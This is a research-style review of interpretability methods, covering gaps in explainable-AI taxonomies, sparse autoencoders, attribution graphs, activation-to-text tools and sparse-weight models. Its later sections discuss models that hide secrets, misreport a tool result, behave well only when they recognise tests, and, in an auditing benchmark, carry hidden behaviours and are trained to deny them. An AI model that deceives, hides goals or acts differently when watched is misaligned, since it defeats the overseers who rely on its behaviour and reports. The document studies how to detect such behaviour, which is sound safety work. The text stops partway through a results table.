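MIB is the closest thing here to Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix, with methods, tasks and a measured score for each combination. But the model performs the tasks, and no doctor or engineer uses the results. Some cells are also better left blank, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model lacks. For example, the small model GPT-2 gets 92% on the sentence task but between 0% and 10% on the others.

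A shared test lets other groups improve on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved results for finding circuits. Non-linear methods substantially improved results for locating variables, which supports the earlier complaint that the field had relied too heavily on linear ones.

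Both halves of MIB start from a behaviour chosen in advance. Testing whether a method can reveal an unexpected behaviour requires something like an auditing game.

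## When does an empty cell mark a missing method?

Some empty cells in tables of methods, like those in MIB, are better left empty, so researchers who use these tables to choose projects need to know why each cell is empty. In *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) merged the schemes of more than 50 surveys, partly to help researchers find combinations of traits that have received little or no attention.

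A cell may be empty for at least six reasons:

- The definitions rule out any method.
- The survey's scope or coding put the relevant methods elsewhere.
- Filling the cell would take only a trivial change to an existing method.
- The work costs too much, or researchers lack access to what it needs.
- Nobody can test the result.
- The cell is a neglected design.

Only the last is a good reason to start designing a method. Chance can also leave a cell empty, especially in a small survey.

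### Definitions, scope and coding

Some taxonomies record both whether a method is built-in and whether it is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any kind of model. The cell for methods that are both is empty because, as Søgaard explains, a built-in method is trained together with the model and so must be compatible with its architecture. This reasoning applies only if "any kind of model" is taken literally. ExpO, one of the eight built-in methods in Zhang and colleagues' table, adds a training penalty that makes a network's attributions more stable. Such a penalty may suit many kinds of neural network, so a table with a column for "most neural networks" could list a built-in method there.

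A mathematical proof can also rule out a combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of reasonable requirements all at once.

Taxonomists sometimes rule out combinations that exist. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers and found two whose taxonomies leave no place for visual or local explanations among methods designed for one kind of model. But many gradient methods are designed for neural networks and explain a single output with a picture.

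Zhang and colleagues leave the cell for post-hoc, global explanation by example empty because they cover only work on deep networks, though they do cite a general approach. The blank also depends on how methods are classified. Representer point selection splits a network's score for one input into contributions from training examples. Zhang and colleagues call it local because it explains one prediction, while Søgaard classifies it as global because he counts any method that fits parameters to a sample as global. Moving it would fill the blank, but it still wouldn't summarize a whole model in a set of examples, as a method in that cell should.

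The contents of a full cell can depend just as much on how methods are classified. Zhang and colleagues list five methods under post-hoc, semi-local attribution, three of them because they compare the input with a reference, such as a blank image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the same three as local, which would leave two methods in the cell.

An empty cell is easier to interpret when the table has a key. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares earlier surveys in a table where a blank means that a survey doesn't address a topic and a circle means that it addresses the topic briefly. It resolves doubtful cases in the earlier survey's favour. Zhang and colleagues' table has no such key for its dashes, so a dash could mean "impossible", "outside our scope" or "we found nothing".

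### Trivial changes and real obstacles

Zhang and colleagues note in their table that attribution methods could explain a hidden neuron, which is a trivial extension. A saliency map uses the gradient ∂y/∂x, where y is the output and x is a pixel. Replacing y with the activation h of a hidden neuron gives ∂h/∂x, a map of the pixels that affect that neuron in that picture. The survey includes an example by Dalvi and colleagues, who ranked the neurons of language networks by importance and drew saliency maps for the top ones to work out their meaning, but the table lists their work only as global.

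A cell can stay empty because the method would need too much computation, as in rule extraction. A rule for a neuron with n yes-or-no inputs might be "if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the output is 1". Each input can appear in the rule as true, appear as false or be left out, which gives 3ⁿ possible conditions, or about 7 × 10²³ for 50 inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm from 1991 that uses the signs of the weights to reduce the search to about 2ⁿ conditions. Another algorithm considers only rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold", and its computation grows roughly as n³, which is 125,000 for 50 inputs.

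The cell for post-hoc, global rules contains 12 papers, but most of their methods date from the early years of neural networks and were tried only on fairly small datasets. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree could faithfully approximate a modern deep network. If their table also sorted methods by network size, the cell for global rules about large networks would probably be nearly empty. Lack of access can create similar gaps. Influence functions need the training data, so outsiders can't use them on a model whose developer keeps that data private.

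The illustrative grid earlier in this report has an empty cell for synthesised images tested by a computed proxy. This fits Zhang and colleagues' remark that nobody has a good measure for such images. But they list seven papers on these visualisations, so the lack of a measure did not stop researchers from studying them, just as it did not stop research on representations in general.

A missing test may only be a missing dataset. Bau and colleagues collected images in which every pixel belonging to a concept, such as "car", has a label. They could then score how well a unit in a vision network matches the concept:

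score = area where both the unit and the concept are present / area where either is present

If a unit is active over 300 pixels, the car covers 500, and the two overlap on 200, the score is 200/600, or about 0.33. Before the dataset existed, researchers could only judge by looking at the pictures.

An empty cell marks a neglected design when none of these explanations applies, or when the only obstacles are ones that somebody could remove. One candidate is the architecture missing from Barbiero and colleagues' comparison. It would guarantee that each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, but nobody has shown that it is feasible.

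### How often chance leaves a cell empty

Suppose a certain kind of method attracts a share p of all papers, and a survey covers n papers chosen independently. The chance that the survey includes none of them is:

P(empty) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a kind of method attracts 3% of papers, the chance that its cell is empty in a survey of 60 papers is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. If the method attracts 1% of papers, the chance is about 55%. A survey would need 99 papers to bring the chance for the 3% method below 5%.

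Zhang and colleagues' table contains about 60 distinct papers, so the example is realistic. The built-in half has only eight papers for 12 cells, which means that at least four cells had to be blank. If each paper were equally likely to land in any of the 12, the expected number of blanks would be:

12 × (11/12)⁸ ≈ 6

The actual number is six. The blanks in that half are therefore no evidence that researchers avoided particular combinations.

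The post-hoc half has 55 entries, for which the same calculation gives an expected 0.1 blank cells. The table has four, counting the cell with the note. Chance alone is a poor explanation for these, although the calculation assumes an even spread of entries, which is unrealistic because some kinds of explanation are much more popular than others.

Papers are also rarely independent. For example, the researchers who introduced tree regularisation later published a regional version. If 60 papers amounted to only 30 independent choices of topic, the chance that the 3% cell would be empty would rise from 16% to 40%.

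### An audit of ten taxonomies

Søgaard's audit found three kinds of defect in ten taxonomies, and each affects how to read a blank.

A taxonomy is redundant when one of its dimensions repeats another, which creates cells that no method can fill. Carvalho and colleagues (2019) separate built-in from post-hoc methods and also "in-model" from "post-model" ones. According to Søgaard, these are the same distinction, which would make a built-in, post-model method a contradiction.

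A taxonomy is incomplete when some methods have no place in it. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) divide methods into those based on gradients, on altering the input and on simplifying the model. Methods that examine the size of weights fit none of these, so the table has no row for them and can't show an empty cell where they are missing. Schwalbe and Finzel found the same problem when they compared five detailed discussions of the traits of methods. Each discussion covered some traits that the others lacked.

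A taxonomy is inconsistent when its categories overlap or mix different questions. Søgaard objects that Zhang and colleagues' types of explanation mix the part of the model under study (hidden semantics) with the form of the explanation (rules or examples). A rule about a hidden neuron could go in either row. One method in Zhang and colleagues' table finds the channels inside a network that are critical for its prediction on a single image. They list it under local rules, but remark that its output is closer to an activation pattern than a real explanation. The method could equally go under local hidden semantics, the cell where they report "no explicit methods".

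The distinction between post-hoc and built-in methods has a similar problem. For a local method, "post-hoc" means after the model has made its prediction, but for a global method it means after training. Søgaard asks how to classify a probe trained alongside the model during its last round of training.

Surveys disagreed about where to place four of the six methods that more than one of them classified. Six is a small sample, and some disagreements are mild. For instance, most surveys classify LIME as local, while one classifies it as both local and global. Even so, if surveys place well-known methods in different cells this often, an empty cell in a single survey is weak evidence of a missing method.

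The audit also shows how hard it is to classify methods consistently. Søgaard argues that explanations based on training examples are necessarily local, and challenges readers to name a global one. But Søgaard's own list of global methods includes representer point selection, which explains predictions through training examples.

### One taxonomy or several?

Speith finds many of the same inconsistencies but doubts that a single taxonomy could be the answer, because the field is too broad for one that is also useful in practice. The eleven papers take four approaches, which suit different readers:

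- Sorting methods by how they work suits people who want to develop new ones.
- Sorting them by the kind of result suits people who need a method for an application.
- Sorting them on separate dimensions, such as local or global, suits people who want an overview of the field.
- Mixing these approaches suits newcomers, although the categories tend to overlap.

On this view, differences between taxonomies are often legitimate. Speith compares them to explanatory pluralism, the position in philosophy of science that a phenomenon may need more than one kind of explanation. Pluralism doesn't justify every difference, though. Two of the papers separate methods that alter the input from methods that use the model's gradients or structure, but they classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in opposite ways.

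The alternative is to record everything. Sokol and Flach describe methods on more than 30 dimensions, but Speith objects that readers then lose the overview a taxonomy should give. The problem would be worse for someone looking for gaps, because thirty yes-or-no dimensions produce over a billion cells, nearly all of them blank.

Several small tables are therefore better for this purpose, especially if they sort the same methods differently. A blank that disappears when someone sorts by result instead of mechanism probably reflects the choice of categories rather than a missing method. Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods classified on many dimensions, which would let researchers make this comparison themselves.

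### Older tools for reading tables

Social scientists faced these problems long before interpretability research existed. In *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research* (1937), the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld called the set of all combinations of some attributes an "attribute space", which sociologists now usually call a property space. Reducing the space means putting several combinations into one class. A functional reduction removes combinations that rarely or never occur. A pragmatic reduction merges combinations whose differences don't matter for the question at hand. A third kind gives each attribute a weight and merges combinations with the same total.

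Lazarsfeld also worked backwards from a list of types to the dimensions that define them. Erich Fromm had proposed four types of authority in families: complete authority, simple authority, lack of authority and rebellion. Lazarsfeld combined three degrees of how strongly parents exercise authority with three degrees of how far children accept it. Fromm's types covered seven of the nine combinations, leaving out weak authority that children willingly accept and weak authority that they reject. Fromm had apparently assumed that neither could occur, but Lazarsfeld pointed out that children "might long for an authority which no one offers them" and suggested further research.

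To reduce parental authority to three degrees in this example, Lazarsfeld had dropped parents who use corporal punishment but don't interfere in their children's activities. He called this combination practically contradictory, but such parents are easy to imagine. A reduction can remove a real case before anyone can notice the blank, so it is worth writing down what each one removes.

The two main kinds of reduction, pragmatic and functional, both work on Zhang and colleagues' table. The pragmatic reduction merges the local and semi-local columns, as they do in a separate table of sample explanations. This leaves 16 cells and reduces the blanks from ten to four. The functional reduction removes two more, because they state that hidden semantics is global by definition. The last two blanks are global explanations by example for finished models and local explanations by example for built-in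 designs. The general approach they cite would fit the first, and ProtoPNet arguably fits the second. At this coarser level, none of the ten blanks marks a missing kind of method. But merging the columns could hide a finer gap, since a method that explains one input may not work for a group of inputs.

Morphological analysis is a more systematic tool. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it and used it in astronomy and the design of jet and rocket engines, according to *General Morphology*, a page from the arts and research network FoAM. Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015) explains how to remove impossible combinations. Analysts check whether two values from different dimensions can coexist, rather than judging whole cells. One impossible pair eliminates every cell that contains it. A table with five dimensions of 4, 4, 4,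 3 and 4 values has 768 cells but only 144 pairs to check. According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), this method typically rules out 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

Whether checking pairs of values takes less work than judging every cell depends on the size of the table. Zhang and colleagues' three dimensions give 26 pairs and only 24 cells, so it is easier to judge the cells directly. The six factors in *FICNN* give 90 pairs and 160 cells, so checking pairs requires fewer checks, but it can miss a conflict that arises only when three values are combined.

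Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- Logical conflicts are contradictions between definitions. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality.
- Empirical conflicts depend on what people know and can do. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, at least not yet.
- Normative conflicts are combinations that people consider ineffective or wrong.

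Distinguishing logical, empirical and normative conflicts shows which blanks in a gap map could change. A logical conflict is permanent unless somebody revises the definitions, but new technology or cheaper computing can remove an empirical one. Normative conflicts need clear labels so that readers don't mistake "not worth doing" for "impossible". Ritchey advises analysts to keep an open mind about combinations that seem strange or implausible at first.

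### A procedure, applied to three cells

These tools and the six reasons suggest a short procedure for any blank:

1. Look for methods that the survey left out or put in another cell.
2. Check whether the definitions contradict each other.
3. Try to fill the cell with a small change to a method from a neighbouring one.
4. Estimate how likely the cell was to be empty by chance.
5. Identify any obstacle of cost, access or testing, and what would remove it.
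6. Name somebody who would use the method, and what for.

The cheap checks come first, and a researcher can stop as soon as one of them explains the blank.

A method for built-in, local hidden semantics would produce a network whose units can be understood from one input at a time. The nearest existing method trains each filter in a vision network to respond to a single pattern, such as the heads of animals, or to stay inactive. Zhang and colleagues list it as global, although one photograph is enough to check which filters are active. Learning what a filter stands for takes more than one photograph. In a picture of a dog, the head, ears and fur are in nearly the same place, so that picture alone can't show which of them the filter responds to. Other pictures could show this, but the explanation would then no longer be local. The procedure stops at step 2 because a unit's meaning depends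 on how it behaves across many inputs.

Post-hoc, semi-local explanation by example would account for a model's predictions on a group of inputs by pointing to known examples. Influence functions can do this with a small change. To find how much a training example z affects a group G, a researcher adds up its influence on each member:

influence(z, G) = sum over x in G of influence(z, x)

The earlier formula for influence needs only the gradient of the error on x. For a group of inputs, the researcher can add the gradients first and do the slow part of the calculation once. The total can be misleading, because influences of +5 on one input and −5 on another add up to zero. Choosing a small, varied set of examples that covers the whole group would take more thought. But the basic version is a trivial extension, so the procedure stops at step 3.

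A method for built-in, local rules would train a network so that a short rule explains each prediction. Tree regularisation comes close, since the path through its small decision tree gives a rule for any input, but it requires the whole network to be simple enough for the tree. The missing method would require only that each prediction has a short rule, which could differ between inputs, so the network as a whole could be more complicated.

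Four post-hoc methods already produce local rules, and ExpO already trains networks to have better local attributions, so the definitions don't rule out a built-in method for local rules. The built-in half has only eight papers, so this cell could easily be empty by chance, which wouldn't make such a method any less feasible or useful.

The main obstacle is that searching for the shortest rule for every training example, over and over during training, would be very slow. The length of a rule also has no usable gradient for training. Tree regularisation had the same difficulty with the size of its trees. It solved this by training a second network to estimate the size from the first network's weights, and something similar might work here.

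Testing would be fairly easy. If a rule mentions only income and debt, researchers can change the other inputs and see whether the prediction stays the same. Plausible users include lenders who have to justify individual credit decisions. Of the three cells, only this one looks like a neglected design, at least as of the survey's publication. A researcher would still have to search later work before starting on it.

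## Were earlier gaps filled, and did filling them help?

Three of the gaps identified in the earlier maps are old enough to check against later work: the small class of methods for representations, the cell for explaining a hidden state on one input, and the shortage of built-in methods. Researchers have since worked on all three, but that doesn't show that the maps prompted the work or that the new methods are useful.

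### Representations: the rise of sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work on representations uses sparse autoencoders. To train one, a researcher collects activations h from a layer of a model. An encoder turns each h into a set of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

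ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose h = (3, 4), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild h exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third direction do the same with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature, whether or not its direction stands for a concept.

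The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With only the third direction in use at strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2 instead of the true value of 5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduces a variant designed to reduce the penalty's side effects. Other versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. This creates a different problem, because it doesn't discourage features that are active very often, and these tend to be unreadable. For example, ten features that are each active on 5% of words incur the same penalty as one that is active on 50% and nine that are never active.

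Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described using sparse autoencoders for interpretability in a forum post in 2022. By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling them up and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

Researchers said they did this work to separate the concepts that a language model packs into the same neurons. Their stated reasons had little to do with surveys. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the earlier hope that sparse autoencoders would make any activation readable, and so make many other tasks easier. Industry labs also had the large models and computing power to try this.

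### Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a classifier using only a few clean features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and harmful requests made innocuous by instructions such as "repeat this in capitals".

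An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

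The researchers then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information about harmful intent.

The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the test slightly understates the value of sparse autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE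 Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss features that are known to exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from a known set of features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

Smith and colleagues turned to other research and speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that their experiment did not test how well the autoencoders decompose a model's activations, since even a perfect decomposition might not make a classifier with few features generalise better. He also argued that using a linear probe only to classify is not really interpretability, so the autoencoders' loss to one should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole,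 not just of sparse autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the team based its view on several failed applications and many known defects, and that such a large gap between the autoencoders and the probe suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

Marks sees most of the value in cases where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted part of a model's reasoning. For example, a classifier may guess people's occupations from their biographies partly by gender. A researcher can look through its features and switch off those for gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, and another commenter doubts that suitable data would often be impossible to collect.

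The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or signs of planning. When researchers already know what they want to find, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. One test on harmful prompts would be weak evidence for this advice on its own, but Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that test, reported similar results on many datasets.

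### Explaining one hidden state: attribution graphs

Zhang and colleagues wrote "No explicit methods" in the cell for explaining a finished model's hidden states on one input. Attribution graphs now do something close to this. A researcher builds one in four steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the input. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how it stands in for layers that are hard to read.
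2. Run the model on one prompt and record which of the transcoder's features are active.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the weak links and read the paths that lead to the output.

In the simplest case, the contribution in step 3 is a product:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × strength of the link from s to t

If s has an activity of 2 and the link has a strength of 0.5, s adds 1 to t. The strength of some links depends on where the model's attention heads move information, so it can change between prompts.

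In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate a case where Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question. When it answered, the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the 491 it had already worked out.

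In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out several faults in attribution graphs. The graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends to particular positions. Links estimated for the model in general are so noisy that researchers have to recompute them for each prompt. The graphs also depend on a substitute for part of the model, so they may reflect the substitute as well as the original.

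### Turning activations into text

Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activations into a second model, the oracle, and asked it questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained it on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting nearby words. They then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One kind of model hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that use only a model's outputs.

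An oracle may answer correctly without reading the model's conclusions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. The oracle can also make a plausible guess based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%.

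Natural language autoencoders avoid the second problem because they write a description without needing a specific question. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in another language. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have raised the same suspicion.

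The descriptions also contain many false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions answered classification questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time. For example, one text gave a person's stage name and real name. The description invented several real names, all wrong, but a reader would still learn that the passage was about somebody's real name.

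A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's internal state, so these figures don't measure errors about the model. They are still a reason for caution, because researchers can check claims about a text much more easily than claims about what a model is "thinking".

Part of the problem is the training, which rewards a description only for helping a second model rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the model writing the descriptions always wrote "Rome" for activations about Paris and the second model learned the swap, reconstruction would be perfect and the description false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into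 French barely affected reconstruction, but a consistent swap like this one would survive translation.

The causal test is better evidence. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits throughout the description, turned the change into an activation, and added it to the model. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

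The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that if activations have length 1, the lowest possible average error for a given description is:

2 − 2|μ|

Here μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is zero, so the error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues' alternative gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

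Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy at the end of training. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

None of these tools helped in an especially demanding test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked other models to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Models with access to sparse autoencoders,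 activation oracles or natural language autoencoders predicted this no better than models that only read the conversation.

The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. In this test, they usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test allowed only tools that read activations, so its results don't apply to patching or steering.

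Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did reason from a gap, but they found it in existing tools, not in a survey. They observed that these tools offered either discovery without labels or readable text, and designed theirs to offer both. Their discussion of related work covers earlier tools, not taxonomies. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design, which suggests that the method became an obvious next step once language models could describe their own activations. That was not yet possible when Zhang and colleagues compiled their table.

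### Built-in interpretability: language models with few connections

Work on built-in methods, Zhang and colleagues' third gap, has produced language models that are easier to analyze. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

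They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the text. Removing this circuit severely damaged performance, but removing the rest of the network did not.

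Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict when the model would fail. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation was useful beyond the model it came from.

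*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Google DeepMind likewise sees no sign that built-in methods will become efficient enough for such systems.

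A possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations. In an early test, Gao and colleagues edited the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the edit into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

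They cite neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gilpin and colleagues. They say they did the work because they were dissatisfied with circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which hide computations that researchers only partly understand. In this case, the shortcomings of one new method led to work on another gap.

### The maps as forecasts

| Gap | New methods | Main benefit so far | Main limit so far |
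|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Sparse autoencoders | Discovering unexpected features | Worse than linear probes at finding a known target |
| A hidden state on one input | Attribution graphs; activation-to-text tools | Suggesting causes of odd behaviour | Unreliable details; no help in predicting the effects of prompt edits |
| Built-in methods | Language models with sparse weights | Small circuits that researchers can test thoroughly | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

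All three gaps attracted work, but this is weak evidence in the maps' favor. The whole field grew quickly over the same period, so many other areas would have attracted work too. The three cases are also unrepresentative, because they are gaps where something notable happened. Even in a random sample, three successes out of three would be consistent with a true success rate of only 37%, because 0.37³ is about 5%. Other areas, such as data attribution, continued to receive little work.

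There is no evidence that the maps caused any of this work. Missing citations don't rule out an influence, because ideas also spread through teaching and conversation. But researchers said they were responding to practical problems with models and earlier tools, and those problems are enough to explain what they did.

The maps were also vague as forecasts, because they showed where work was possible but not which methods would succeed, or when. Someone trying to fill the cell for hidden states in 2020 would have lacked the language models that now write the descriptions. A note on what was holding each area back would have helped that person more than an empty cell.

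How much filling a gap helps depends heavily on which methods already exist elsewhere in the table. Sparse autoencoders produced information that researchers had previously lacked, but linear probes detected harmful prompts better and with less compute. An empty cell does not show whether such an alternative exists. But a comparison on one task can miss later benefits. Work on sparse autoencoders supplied methods for attribution graphs, and its failures helped motivate the sparse models. Three cases are too few to estimate how often a disappointing method leads to later benefits like these.

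## Which gaps matter for alignment?

Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts, a target that researchers could name and label. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often has no such target. A developer may want to find a flaw that nobody has thought of, learn whether a model is deceiving people, or check whether training removed a flaw or only hid it.

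### What the three uses require

| Use | Question | Data available | A test that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unnamed flaw | What does the model encode, and does it act on it? | The model and ordinary text | Investigators find a flaw without knowing what to look for |
| Detect deception | Why did the model give this output? | The record of one incident; labelled lies only from staged situations | Investigators tell deceptive models from innocent ones that look suspicious |
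| Check a repair | Does the model still represent the flaw? | The model before and after; labelled examples of the flaw | Investigators predict whether the flaw can return, then try to bring it back |

A search for an unnamed flaw usually starts with representations, because there is no suspicious output to explain yet. Methods that need labelled examples of the flaw can't start at all. To train a probe for a secret loyalty, a researcher needs text in which the model shows that loyalty, and so must already suspect it. Unlabelled text may not be enough either. If the flaw appears on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it:

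0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

This favours methods that need only the weights, generate their own inputs, or pick up traces of a flaw on ordinary text.

Deception raises a prediction-level question. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that adds a security vulnerability to important monitoring code. The model could be scheming (deliberately working against its developers) or confused, and the two cases call for very different responses. Investigators have a record of the incident, but probably no labelled examples of real deception by the model. They can tell a model to lie and train a probe on the results, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception. The test also has to include non-deceptive models, because otherwise a method that labels every model deceptive would get a perfect score.

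Checking a repair is easier for existing methods. The developers already know the flaw, so they can collect labelled examples and train a probe.

In the illustrative grid, the first two uses belong in the "real task" column, in the rows for no data or unlabelled data. The natural language autoencoder is the only entry there, and the counts of published tests also include few real tasks.

A developer could skip interpretability and watch how a model behaves in tests, but a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none that it does. If it never recognises a test, ten independent clean results lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.01%. If it recognises 90% of tests, a flawed model passes each one with probability 0.95, so the chance falls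 only to about 6%:

0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

This problem has already come up in practice. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where descriptions of its activations mentioned a test even though the model hadn't written about one.

### What auditing games found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The stronger method also penalised examples of admissions.

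An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model using only ordinary chat or chat plus one of 12 extra tools. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them matched. The agent made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
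| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
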